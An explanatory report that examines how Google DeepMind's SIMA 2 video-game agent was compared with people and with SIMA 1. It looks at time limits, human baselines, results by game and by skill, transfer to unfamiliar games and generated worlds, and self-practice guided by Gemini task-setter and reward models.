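For the held-out games ASKA and Minecraft, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. Participants received written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, but no help with particular tasks. Because the team found that people could learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, it measured only their first attempts, on 25 tasks in ASKA and 16 in Minecraft. Human scores in ASKA therefore reflect how newcomers perform in their first few minutes, unlike those in Valheim, which come from practised players.

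Human success depends heavily on skill and effort, even among people who know the environment. In the 2022 Playhouse tests, the average paid participant succeeded about 73% of the time, while experts could get close to 100% on the same scenarios. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 human failures and found that the participant never attempted the task in 25 of them and was clumsy or inattentive in another 19.

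*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, suggests financial rewards as one way to get strong performance from a human comparison group. The SIMA Team paid its participants for their time, but its paper mentions no reward for success. If the players had little reason to try hard, the human baseline understates what they could do.

The team gave people the same tasks and time limits as the agents. This follows the advice in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, which recommends matching the two tests as closely as possible, down to the individual trials, because a mismatch can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. For chains of instructions, however, SIMA 2 saw one step at a time, whereas people saw all the steps at once and had to complete them in order. It is hard to say which side this helped,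 because seeing the whole list lets a player plan ahead, but the list takes longer to read and the player may move on to the next step too soon.

Giving an agent the same screen and controls as human players removes a bigger source of unfairness. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how an early version of AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals when it could see the whole visible part of the map at once. DeepMind then required the agent to move the camera around as a human does, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. A single match proves little, but it shows why people complain about such details.

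Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no comparison between humans and AI in a game can be completely fair. The SIMA tests partly support this. SIMA 2 sees the same picture as a human player, but it doesn't have to move a physical hand, and it doesn't get distracted while waiting for an instruction.

### What time limits do to a human baseline

Some tasks in the 2025 suite had time limits as short as three seconds. According to *SIMA 2*, people often struggled to finish in time because they weren't always paying attention when a task began, the testing system added delays, and they couldn't operate the controls as fluidly as the agent.

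Suppose a player has three seconds to open the inventory. The picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, the player needs one second to notice and read the instruction, and the key press takes 0.2 seconds to reach the game. That leaves 1.6 seconds to decide what to do and press the right key. A player who looks away for the first two seconds will fail, however well they know the game.

Delay affects agents too, but SIMA 1's training compensated for it, whereas a person has to get used to it while playing.

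Because of these problems, the SIMA Team also plots how well people did without the time limits, and describes this as an approximate upper bound on performance. The timed result measures how often people complete a task within the limit, while the untimed result is closer to measuring whether they can do it at all. The two results differed substantially in combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim typically means crouching, approaching from downwind, and chasing the deer if it bolts, so even a good hunter may run out of time.

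SIMA 2 has no untimed score, so comparing it with the untimed human result is lopsided. It is unclear how much extra time would help SIMA 2. In the two unseen games, the team noticed that people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored poorly. More time may not help much if an agent keeps searching in the wrong place. The team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons between SIMA 2 and people in those games, and the same caution seems sensible for the other games.

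Testing conditions can affect how well people score. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 153 people and 20 AI models on questions about images, taken from ten existing benchmarks. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they answered 67% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they answered 81% correctly. On one benchmark the difference was 24 percentage points. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people did in the first condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the second.

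The order of question and image also changed between those two conditions, though time mattered more. An 80-millisecond glimpse is also far shorter than a three-second limit in a game, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to SIMA 2. The reversal is still relevant, because SIMA 2's average score is only a few points below the human one, and a modest change in the time limit could decide which is higher.

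Few researchers report such conditions. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks and found only one that stated a time limit for its human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists the time given to people among the minimum details that any report with a human baseline should include.

By that standard, the SIMA 2 paper does better than most. It states that people had the same time limits as the agents and shows results both ways. But it gives only the shortest limit, not a typical one, and doesn't state how many people played. The announcement is less informative, because its chart caption gives a success rate for "humans" without mentioning whether they had a time limit.

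## The doubled success rate and the remaining gap to humans

Google DeepMind first compared SIMA 1 with people in a single game, No Man's Sky. In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues gave the agent and experienced players tasks ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The players succeeded on 60% of the tasks, SIMA 1 on 34%, and the version of the agent without language on 11%.

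An agent can reach a success rate of 11% without any instruction. Experienced human players scored 49 points above that baseline, and SIMA 1 scored 23 points above it, a little under half the human gain.

The best possible score is harder to determine. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that 100% may be out of reach for anyone, because judges disagree about some of the more ambiguous tasks.

The 2025 comparison, with its scores of 31% for SIMA 1, 65% for SIMA 2 and about 71% for people, covers many games.

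### What the 2025 averages measure

The figures in Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*, cover only games that SIMA 2 had trained on, although the tests began from saved positions that were not in its training data.

The paper *SIMA 2* gives two averages for each agent, one for tasks that human raters judged and one for tasks that software judged. The human-judged average covers six games, and the software-judged one adds Space Engineers and three research environments. The announcement has only one set of figures, and its caption doesn't mention which kind of judging produced them. This probably matters little for the size of the improvement, since the SIMA Team found the doubling "remarkably consistent" across the two kinds of task.

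The paper averages over environments, which normally means each environment counts equally, however many tasks it contains. A game with 20 tasks would then affect the result as much as a game with 200.

The people who scored 71% most likely had a time limit, although the announcement doesn't mention one. People did better without one, so if 71% were their untimed score, their timed score would have been lower, and SIMA 2's 65% might have equalled or beaten it. The SIMA Team would then have had little reason to write that SIMA 2 was "approaching" human performance. Neither document confirms this reading.

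### Three ways to describe the same improvement

The three averages support several descriptions of SIMA 2's progress, all of them correct.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2's success rate against SIMA 1's | 65 ÷ 31 | 2.1 times as high |
| SIMA 2's failure rate against SIMA 1's | 35 ÷ 69 | About half |
| Share of SIMA 1's gap to people that SIMA 2 closed | 34 ÷ 40 | 85% |
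| SIMA 2's failure rate against people's | 35 ÷ 29 | 1.2 times as high |

The significance of a doubled success rate depends heavily on the starting point. An agent that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its success rate but is still too unreliable to be useful. SIMA 2 can't double its success rate again because it is already at 65%.

The failure rate is more informative than the success rate for someone who wants to use the agent. SIMA 2 fails at about a third of instructions, down from more than two-thirds for SIMA 1. That is a large improvement, but most people would still find it tiresome to play with a companion that fails this often.

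Saying that SIMA 2 closed 85% of the gap makes the work sound almost finished. This description also depends most on the human baseline. The paper's text doesn't give a human success rate without time limits, so the table includes some possible values.

| Human success rate | Gap left for SIMA 2 | Share of SIMA 1's gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (reported) | 6 points | 85% |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 15 points | 69% |
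| 90% (hypothetical) | 25 points | 58% |
| 100% (perfect play) | 35 points | 49% |

SIMA 2's performance is the same in every row. If people could do 90% of the tasks given enough time, the gap would be about four times as wide as reported. The paper's phrase "nearly closing the gap" would then be hard to defend, but the announcement's more modest "a significant portion of the gap" would still be accurate.

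SIMA 1 also did worse compared with people in 2025 than it had in 2024. On the No Man's Sky tasks in 2024, it trailed people by 26 percentage points and reached 57% of their success rate. On the 2025 tests, it trailed them by 40 points and reached 44%. Some change was to be expected, because the 2024 comparison used only one game and different scoring rules. SIMA 2 closed 85% of the wider 2025 gap, not 85% of the gap Google DeepMind originally reported.

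Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the question now was when SIMA would surpass humans at solving problems. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, was more restrained in the university's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games hadn't succeeded, and described playing in real time from the picture alone as "hard mode".

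Togelius's comment is closer to what the tests measure. Most of the tests' difficulty seems to come from seeing and acting quickly enough, and many of the tasks, such as opening an inventory or exiting a house, involve little problem-solving. An agent that scored above 71% would be better than these players at carrying out short instructions within these time limits, but not necessarily at working out what to do in a game.

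### Results by game

In 2024, SIMA 1 did best in simpler settings: in Playhouse, and in WorldLab, a research environment with a small set of intuitive mechanics such as sensors and doors. It did worse in the commercial games and in Construction Lab, where agents build things such as ramps and bridges from connecting blocks.

SIMA 2 improved substantially in the commercial games. The SIMA Team takes this as a sign that the agent handles varied scenery, menus and complex game mechanics better.

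The table lists the ten environments that SIMA 2 trained on and how the team judged attempts in each. The last column is important for assessing whether the comparison was fair to SIMA 1.

| Environment | Human-judged tasks | Automatically judged tasks | Did the main SIMA 1 agent train on it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goat Simulator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No Man's Sky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfactory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
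| Valheim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hydroneer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wobbly Life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Space Engineers | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Construction Lab | No | Yes | Yes |
| Playhouse | No | Yes | Yes |
| WorldLab | No | Yes | Yes |

On the human-judged tasks, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 in all six games. On the automatically judged tasks, the paper's main text reports an improvement in all environments, while the chart's caption reports a significant improvement in "nearly all" of them. Both could be true if the improvement in one environment was too small to count as significant.

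The paper shows the results for individual games in a bar chart, and its text describes them only in general terms. SIMA 2 came close to human performance "in many cases", which implies that it didn't in others.

The gap can also be small on average but large in particular games. If the 6-point gap is an equally weighted average over the seven commercial games, and SIMA 2 exactly matches people in five of them, it would trail them by an average of 21 points in the other two. Someone playing one of those two games with SIMA 2 would have a much weaker partner than the 6-point average suggests.

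### Results by skill

The SIMA Team also sorted the tasks into skill categories and compared the agents with people on eight common ones.

| Skill | Example tasks | How SIMA 2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Use a workbench, talk to a character | Close to people |
| Object management | Drop a stone, purchase a chair | Close to people |
| Navigation | Exit the house, run to the starship | Better than SIMA 1 |
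| Menu use | Open the inventory, place a waypoint on the map | Better than SIMA 1 |
| Tool use | Equip the hammer, scan for resources | Better than SIMA 1 |
| Construction | Craft a stone axe, repair a wall | Better than SIMA 1 |
| Resource gathering | Mine limestone, pick berries, fish | Better than SIMA 1, but further behind people |
| Combat | Defeat a greyling (a small monster), hunt a deer | Better than SIMA 1, but further behind people |

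The paper's text singles out only the first two and the last two categories for comparison with people.

SIMA 2 probably does well at interaction and object management because these tasks tend to be short and forgiving. To drop a stone, a player must select it and press the right key. To use a workbench, the player must recognise it, walk up to it and press a key that the game often displays on screen. The workbench doesn't move, so an agent that stops too far away can take another step and try again. Gemini's knowledge of what objects look like helps the agent recognise them, and the rest requires little precision.

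The SIMA Team doesn't explain why resource gathering lags behind. One likely reason is that it combines several other skills. A player gathering wood in Valheim may need to find a tree, walk to it, equip an axe, keep swinging until the tree falls, and pick up the wood. An agent could be good at each of these steps and still fail often, because one mistake can make the whole task fail. Many resources are also out of sight at the start, so the player has to decide where to look.

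Combat is even harder, and the SIMA Team attributes SIMA 2's weakness at it partly to the physical difficulty of the tasks. Its example is the Valheim deer hunt, which requires a quick attack and, if the deer escapes, split-second decisions and some luck.

Unlike a tree, a deer can move while the agent selects an action, so it may no longer be where it was in the latest frame by the time SIMA 2 swings. A bad swing is also a bigger setback in a hunt, because the deer runs and the player has to chase it instead of ambushing it. A bad swing at a tree wastes only about a second.

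SIMA 2 lags behind even the timed human score in combat, and it would lag much further behind the untimed one.

In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues found that the hardest tasks for SIMA 1 were those requiring precise actions or spatial understanding, such as combat, tool use and building. Of these three, the 2025 paper lists only combat as a remaining weakness. SIMA 2 may have made more progress with tools and building than with combat, but this is weak evidence because the two papers used different tasks.

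Combat isn't a permanent barrier for agents that play from the screen, either. Zou reports that Lumine 2 made hours of meaningful progress in Black Myth: Wukong, an action game built around difficult fights. Lumine 2 hasn't been run on the SIMA tests, so its combat performance can't be compared directly with SIMA 2's.

### Whether the comparison was fair to SIMA 1

The 2025 tests included things SIMA 1's developers had never designed it for, such as longer chains of tasks and, according to the announcement, more complex instructions. This is fair if the purpose is to find out which agent is more useful, because SIMA 1's failures on complex instructions are real failures. But the tests are less useful for measuring how much better SIMA 2 is at the simple tasks SIMA 1 was built for.

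A more serious concern is that SIMA 2 had trained on Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Space Engineers, while the original SIMA 1 apparently had not. Abi Raad and colleagues had kept Hydroneer and Wobbly Life for testing the agent on unfamiliar games. The studio behind Space Engineers was already a project partner in 2024, but the earlier paper doesn't list the game among its environments.

This wouldn't matter if the SIMA Team had trained SIMA 1 further before the new tests, but *SIMA 2* gives conflicting evidence about whether they did. The paper uses "SIMA 1" to mean the agent from the team's earlier work, which suggests the original version. But it also describes the comparison as "within environments seen during training". If that phrase applies to both agents, SIMA 1 must have had further training.

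The table gives a rough estimate of how much SIMA 1's more limited training could have contributed to the doubling. It assumes that SIMA 1's 31% is an equally weighted average over the seven commercial games and that SIMA 1 had trained on only four of them. For different assumed success rates in the other three games, it shows what SIMA 1's success rate would have been in the four it had trained on. The last column shows SIMA 2's improvement over a SIMA 1 trained on all seven, assuming the extra training would have raised its success rate in the other three to the same level as in the four.

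| SIMA 1's success in the three unfamiliar games, relative to the four familiar ones | SIMA 1's success in the familiar games | SIMA 2's improvement over an equally trained SIMA 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 31% | 2.1 times |
| 60% as high | 37% | 1.7 times |
| Zero | 54% | 1.2 times |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues trained extra agents, each without action training in one environment, and tested them in that environment. In some environments, these agents did about as well as the specialists trained on that environment alone. The main agent outperformed the specialists by 67% on average, so an agent that only matched them would reach about 60% of the main agent's level. Unfamiliar games could therefore plausibly have lowered SIMA 1's average by several points, and the 2.1-fold improvement might have been closer to 1.7-fold if both agents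 had trained on the same games.

Unfamiliar games can't explain the whole improvement, though. SIMA 2 also beat SIMA 1 on human-judged tasks in four games SIMA 1 had trained on: Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. An average over only those four would be a better measure of progress between the two agents than the published average.

SIMA 1's training matters less for the comparison with people. SIMA 2's 65% and the human 71% don't depend on it, so the remaining gap is 6 points either way. But if an equally trained SIMA 1 would have scored 37%, SIMA 2 closed 28 of 34 points, or 82% of the gap instead of 85%. So the claim that SIMA 2 closed most of the gap holds up better than the claim that it doubled SIMA 1's success rate. The human time limits are a bigger problem for the claim about the gap than SIMA 1's training is.

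### How people and agents fail

The SIMA Team bases its warning about direct comparisons on failures in ASKA and Minecraft, where people tended to run out of time and agents tended to explore poorly. The paper doesn't describe the agent's failures in the training games in the same detail.

An agent that explores poorly might keep circling a clearing that has no berries when told to find some, or set off in an unpromising direction. SIMA 2's short memory probably makes this worse, because the agent may have no record of where it has already looked. A person searching the same forest would usually remember, but might be slow to start or fumble with the controls.

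These differences make the averages hard to interpret. In the following invented example, 100 tasks produce the same averages as the real tests.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | People succeed on | Agent succeeds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tasks with the target in view | 60 | 35 | 55 |
| Slower tasks with the target out of sight | 40 | 36 | 10 |
| All tasks | 100 | 71 | 65 |

The agent in this example is much better than people at the quick tasks (92% against 58%) and much worse at the searches (25% against 90%), so calling it almost as good as a person would be misleading for both. The agent would be the better choice for opening menus quickly, but a person would be better for finding berries in an unfamiliar forest.

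The overall result also depends on the mix of tasks. If there were 80 quick tasks and 20 searches, with success rates on each type unchanged, the agent would score 78% and people 65%. AI would then appear to have overtaken humans, even though neither's abilities had changed. A longer time limit would probably favor people, because more of their failed attempts than the agent's would become successes.

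The real differences are probably less extreme, and the SIMA Team leaves measuring them in detail to future research. But its results by skill suggest a similar pattern, since SIMA 2 comes closest to people on tasks such as using a workbench and does less well at gathering resources, which often involves searching.

It would also help to know whether SIMA 2 fails at the same tasks every time. If it had a 35% chance of failing at any task, independently on each attempt, a second attempt would raise its success rate to about 88%, but a second attempt would not help if it always failed at the same 35% of tasks. The average is 65% in both cases, but the first agent would be far more useful where failure does little harm. The Minecraft team that Faldor and colleagues tested could keep going after hundreds of deaths because its players came back to life and recovered one another's items. Retrying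 a deer hunt is harder because the agent has to find another deer first.

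## Performance in worlds absent from training

SIMA 2 has a 65% success rate in its training games, but there is less published evidence on how much of that success carries over to other worlds.

### New starting states, new tasks and new games

A test can be new to an agent in several ways. Suppose an agent trained in Valheim, often chopping down trees near the player's first camp. Sending it to a forest on another island gives it a new starting state. If its training never involved rafts, asking it to build one gives it a new task in a known game. Putting it in ASKA gives it a new game, where the trees look different and the axe is in an unfamiliar menu.

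| What is new | Tests that cover it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | SIMA 2's tests in its training games | Success rates |
| Task | Instructions in French, in emojis or as riddles ("ripe tomato") | Single demonstrations |
| Game | SIMA 1 with one environment left out; SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Success rates |
| Game | SIMA 2 in The Gunk and in worlds generated by Genie 3 | Single demonstrations |

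The evidence on new tasks is the weakest. *SIMA 2* at one point describes its tests in the training games as covering "held-out tasks", but its methods section mentions only new starting states. The paper also gives "Craft a stone axe" as an example of both a task that people recorded for the project and a test task. SIMA 2 had therefore probably trained on some of the test instructions from different starting states. Its 65% success rate shows that it can cope with unfamiliar starting states, but not how it would handle an instruction it had never practised.

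### SIMA 1 with one environment left out

Abi Raad and colleagues ran each of their extra versions of SIMA 1 in the one environment missing from its training and compared it with the specialist for that environment. The chart in Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement gives these approximate averages:

| Agent | Performance relative to the specialist |
|---|---|
| Trained on all environments | 165% |
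| Specialist | 100% |
| Trained on all environments except the one tested | 90% |
| Trained on all environments, but without language | Just above 30% |

In an environment it had never acted in, an agent performed a little over half as well as one that had trained there. It was nearly as good as a specialist, but the specialists often failed too. If the fully trained agent succeeded 34% of the time in a game, these average ratios would put the specialist's success rate at about 21% and that of the agent new to the game at about 19%.

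Even where the two kinds of agent had similar scores, the specialists did well at interactions peculiar to their game, while the agents new to a game did well at skills that many games share, such as going down a hill or grabbing an object of a given colour. Colours look the same from game to game, and most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with things. An agent that has learned such conventions can do quite a lot in its first minute in a new game, but it won't know how to do anything specific to that game.

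Some of the supposedly unseen environments were also not entirely new to the agents, because the researchers had fine-tuned the agents' shared vision models on images from those environments, including scenery and menus.

The vision models had not trained on Goat Simulator 3, yet the agent that had never played the game did about as well as the specialist, so familiar images can't fully explain the transfer. However, the specialist had little data to learn from, which probably made it unusually easy to match.

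Transfer was especially strong in WorldLab, for reasons that wouldn't apply to most new games. A relatively large share of its test tasks required only general skills. It also uses the same engine as Google DeepMind's other research environments, and the WorldLab specialist may have performed worse because it was trained partly on recordings of older versions. Since the average weights all seven environments equally, WorldLab probably makes SIMA 1 look somewhat better at new games than it was.

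### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

The SIMA Team tested both agents in ASKA and Minecraft, which neither had trained on. In ASKA, software checked the screen for signs of success. For Minecraft, the team took 50 tasks from MineDojo, an existing collection of tests that can check success from the game's internal state. The tasks cover combat, harvesting and crafting, and each comes in 15 random configurations.

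The paper reports that SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 types of Minecraft task (harvesting dirt and fighting a spider). SIMA 2 completed 26, including harvesting coal and fighting zombies.

SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 task types, but its success rate may have been lower than 52%. The count presumably includes every type that it completed at least once, and it may have failed in many of the 15 configurations. The rate would be 52% only if it had succeeded in every configuration of all 26 types. The gain over SIMA 1 implies that the rate was above 10%, so these figures alone place it somewhere between 10% and 52%.

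These results rule out some published figures. The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* gives success rates in the new games of 45 to 75% for SIMA 2 and 15 to 30% for SIMA 1, but an agent that completes two of 50 equally weighted task types can't score above 4%. The ranges are closer to the results from the training games, where SIMA 2 averaged 65% and SIMA 1 averaged 31%.

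In ASKA, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. When told to find a campfire, it struggled, although it had encountered campfires in other games. SIMA 2 wrote that it would look around first, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked over, and reported that it had found one.

SIMA 2 could also sometimes use unfamiliar menus by reading the text on their buttons. But it struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in the training games, until it had practised.

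SIMA 1's poor results in both games are compatible with the 2024 finding that agents new to an environment nearly matched specialists. The 2024 figure compares these agents with specialists that were themselves unreliable, on tests that included simple actions such as jumping. The 2025 figures are absolute success rates on a harder mix of tasks. The SIMA Team also suspects that Minecraft's abstract appearance and the specialised knowledge it requires held SIMA 1 back.

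SIMA 2's success rate in Minecraft, at most 52%, is also lower than its 65% in familiar games. But the Minecraft tasks were different and may have been harder, so the difference doesn't show how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. Researchers could measure that effect better by repeating the 2024 experiment with SIMA 2, for example by training a version without Valheim and comparing it with the full agent in that game. The paper reports no such test. It provides good evidence that SIMA 2 handles new games better than SIMA 1 does, but it doesn't show how much worse SIMA 2 performs when a game is new.

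### First attempts by human newcomers

People who had never played these games also did badly, succeeding on roughly 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team takes this as a sign that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is "approaching" that of a first-time player.

These human scores are rough estimates. They match 3 successes in 16 attempts in MineDojo and 8 in 25 in ASKA, but the paper doesn't state how many attempts people made. If they made one per task, a single extra success in each game would have raised the scores to 25% and 36%, and the usual 95% confidence intervals would run from about 7% to 43% in MineDojo and from 17% to 52% in ASKA. More attempts would reduce the effect of chance, but 16 tasks would still be a small sample of what players do in Minecraft.

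The comparison is also weak because the text gives no SIMA 2 score for the subset of tasks given to humans, which the SIMA Team describes as representative. If those tasks were harder than the rest, the newcomers would look worse relative to SIMA 2 than they really were. The results support the claim that SIMA 2 and newcomers both fail often in these games, but they don't establish which is better.

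People improve within two or three tasks, which matters more than their exact starting score. A newcomer who fails to gather wood in ASKA may still learn where the trees are and which key opens the inventory, which will help with the next task. By the fourth task, 32% may be far too low an estimate of what that person can do.

SIMA 2 doesn't learn from its attempts in this way. Playing doesn't change its neural network, and its context window is too short to hold what it has seen for long. Its developers can train it further on its own attempts, but until they do, it is likely to be about as good at its twentieth task in ASKA as at its first. So even if SIMA 2 matched human newcomers on first attempts, a person would probably be the better companion within an hour.

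NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a 2026 argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that the real test of general game-playing is learning a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours. They considered this far beyond existing systems. SIMA 2's first-attempt scores can't confirm or refute that view, because they measure the ability the agent already has when it starts a game, not what it learns by playing.

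AI models show signs of progress on a related ability, working out unexplained rules. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that tests whether models can infer such rules by exploring, and reports that Anthropic's Fable model shows some ability to do so.

### How new Minecraft is to a Gemini model

The Gemini model inside SIMA 2 had almost certainly trained on many Minecraft guides and images. The guides explain that a player needs a pickaxe to collect cobblestone, and screenshots show what a zombie looks like. Minecraft was therefore probably new to SIMA 2 only in a limited sense, as it would be to a person who had studied this material but never played.

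Knowledge of a game isn't enough by itself. Ordinary Gemini models did very badly in SIMA 2's training games, some of which have plenty of guides online. To harvest cobblestone in Minecraft, the agent still has to find some, face it, and hold down the mouse button. SIMA 2 had practised similar movements in other games, and it probably succeeded in Minecraft by combining those skills with Gemini's existing knowledge. This kind of generalisation is useful because many of the games people want help with are popular and well documented.

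But the Minecraft result provides little evidence of how SIMA 2 would do in a game whose rules it had never read about. SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 is also hard to interpret, because SIMA 1 had no comparable source of knowledge about Minecraft. SIMA 2 may have succeeded at some of its 24 additional task types because it knew the game better, not because it was better at adapting to new ones. The paper reports no scores for ordinary Gemini models in MineDojo, which would have shown how well an agent can do with knowledge of the game but no training in how to act.

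Epoch AI, a research organisation that also uses games to study how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, recommends somewhat obscure games for this reason. ASKA comes closer to that standard because it is so recent that Gemini had much less chance to train on material about it. Success in ASKA is therefore better evidence that the agent can work out what to do from the screen.

ASKA is also an imperfect test. It had been available for about 17 months when Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, so some discussion of it may have entered Gemini's training data. Like Valheim, on which SIMA 2 had trained extensively, ASKA is a Viking survival game in which players gather resources, craft tools, build and fight. Minecraft probably looks less like the training games but is much better documented. On balance, ASKA is still the better test, because its overlap with Valheim is in general skills that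 an agent should be able to carry over, while guides to Minecraft can supply specific answers.

### Demonstrations in The Gunk and Genie 3

ASKA and Minecraft are open-world games about gathering and building, so they still have a lot in common with the training games. The SIMA Team therefore chose two further settings, but didn't measure success rates in either.

SIMA 2 completed the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, up to a checkpoint called "Campsite", with a person giving it instructions throughout. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of the black and red substance that gives the game its name. The team stopped there but believes the agent could probably have gone further.

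This is good evidence that individual skills carry over to a rather different game, but not that SIMA 2 could play The Gunk alone, because the person decided what to do next. A person can also make the agent's job easier by choosing instructions it is likely to manage or rephrasing one that fails. The paper doesn't report how many instructions the agent needed or how often it failed.

The worlds from Genie 3 were new in a stricter sense because Genie 3 generated each one on demand. No guide to them could exist, and no recording of them could have been in the training data. The SIMA Team requested photorealistic natural and urban scenes, although SIMA 2 had learned to act only in games and research environments. The agent followed instructions to walk to specific points of interest in a wide range of these scenes. Google DeepMind calls this "an unprecedented level of adaptability" in its announcement,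 *SIMA 2*.

That description overstates what the demonstrations show. Although the scenes were new, their contents were familiar, because Gemini had trained on huge numbers of images, surely including many of streets, houses and forests. Photorealistic scenes may even be easier for it to interpret than stylised game art. The controls were also familiar, because Genie 3 accepts ordinary keyboard and mouse input. The agent mainly had to transfer the ability to walk towards something it could recognise, which is among the simplest skills in the SIMA tests.

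Still, in the scenes that the team chose to show, SIMA 2 navigated without the features of game graphics, such as highlighted objects or on-screen markers, that an agent trained only on games might have learned to depend on. Walking to a landmark doesn't test whether it could learn unfamiliar rules, however realistic the landmark looks. Hadsell and colleagues' Genie 4, with its more advanced physics and natural human motion, could support more demanding tests, such as asking an agent to follow a moving person or work out how an unfamiliar object behaves when pushed.

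## Learning from practice without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 doesn't learn while it plays, so lasting improvement at an unfamiliar game requires further training. More recordings of human players would help, but someone would have to make them for every new game. The SIMA Team instead had Gemini models invent tasks and judge the agent's attempts, so that it could train on them.

### How the practice loop works

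A Gemini model called the task setter observes the running game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that looks achievable from the current position. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The scored attempt joins a bank of earlier ones. The developers train a new version of the agent on this bank, and the new version goes back into the game.

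The reward model uses a written rubric to score whether the agent completed the task and how directly, with deductions for unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The task setter can use these scores to choose more tasks that exercise the agent's weak skills.

SIMA 2 learned to extinguish a campfire in ASKA through this kind of practice. The paper *SIMA 2* doesn't list the scores for each round, so the ones in the table are invented.

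| Round | Ten attempts at "Extinguish the campfire" | Scores | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent usually walks to the fire and stops. Once, after wandering about, it happens to press the right key. | Nine between 10 and 30, one of 55 | It presses that key more often when it is near a fire |
| 2 | It puts out the fire four times, usually after a detour. | 20 to 75 | It presses the key more reliably |
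| 3 | It puts out the fire nine times. | 40 to 90 | It takes a shorter route |

The one lucky attempt in round 1 matters because it gives training a good attempt to reinforce. An agent that pressed keys at random might never reach the fire. SIMA 2 avoided this problem because it could already walk up to objects and interact with them.

### Two experiments in ASKA

In the first experiment, the SIMA Team tested whether repeated practice improves performance, using a fixed set of tasks instead of the task setter. The tasks included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. For comparison, the team recorded people with several hours of experience in ASKA doing the same tasks, and the reward model scored these recordings too.

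After practice, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on all the tasks, up from less than a quarter, and its average score was higher than the experienced players'. It may still have failed some attempts. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, two failed attempts at 20 and two attempts at 90 would still give 55.

The team tested SIMA 2 only on tasks it had practised, so the experiment shows that the agent can learn particular tasks from its own attempts, but not how much this practice helps with other tasks in ASKA.

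In the second experiment, the task setter chose what SIMA 2 practised and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player progress through the game. It gave SIMA 2 extra practice with the crafting menu, an early weakness, until the agent could use it. A person then guided the trained agent through a new game, one instruction at a time. Within an hour, the agent had built a shelter and got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

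A person chose the order of the steps, so the agent did not play independently for the hour. The test was still harder than the fixed set, because building a shelter requires materials, tools and the right menus, and a failure at any of these would have delayed the agent.

### Practice in generated worlds

The SIMA Team also ran the loop in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, using urban scenes for practice and natural scenes for testing. In most tasks, the agent had to find and walk to an object, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom in a natural landscape.

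After practice, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on more than half of the natural tasks, which it had not practised. The paper's text gives no exact count for either group. The points are on the reward model's scale, so a 25-point gain could turn a failure into a success (30 to 55) or leave it a failure (20 to 45).

The improvement in natural scenes suggests that SIMA 2 learned more than the layout of a few streets. But it may have learned a fairly simple skill, such as walking straight to a target and stopping there, which would raise its scores in a forest as well as in a city. Since it improved on a "majority" of natural tasks, practice may also have made no difference or done harm on many others.

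In *Genie 3*, a talk on the model, Ball and Spencer describe such worlds as an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents. There is no evidence yet from its successor, Genie 4, that this works on a larger scale. Hadsell and colleagues list training agents like SIMA among its future applications but report no training gains.

Genie 4 is more realistic, but it supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. That is long enough to practise walking to a mushroom, but far too short to practise building a shelter from scratch. On-screen text is often legible only if the user included it in the initial description, which makes it hard to practise using menus. Objects can also change or vanish. A campfire might disappear while the agent is looking away, and a reward model could wrongly score this as success.

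### When the reward model is wrong

Reward models can make mistakes in ordinary games too, and these mistakes do the most damage when the agent is still bad at a task. For example, a reward model might pass 95% of real successes and 10% of failures.

| Agent's true success rate | Share of passed attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 90% |

When an agent actually succeeds in 5% of its attempts, two-thirds of the attempts that pass are failures. If these grading errors are random, they mostly slow learning, because the failures that pass have little in common for the agent to learn.

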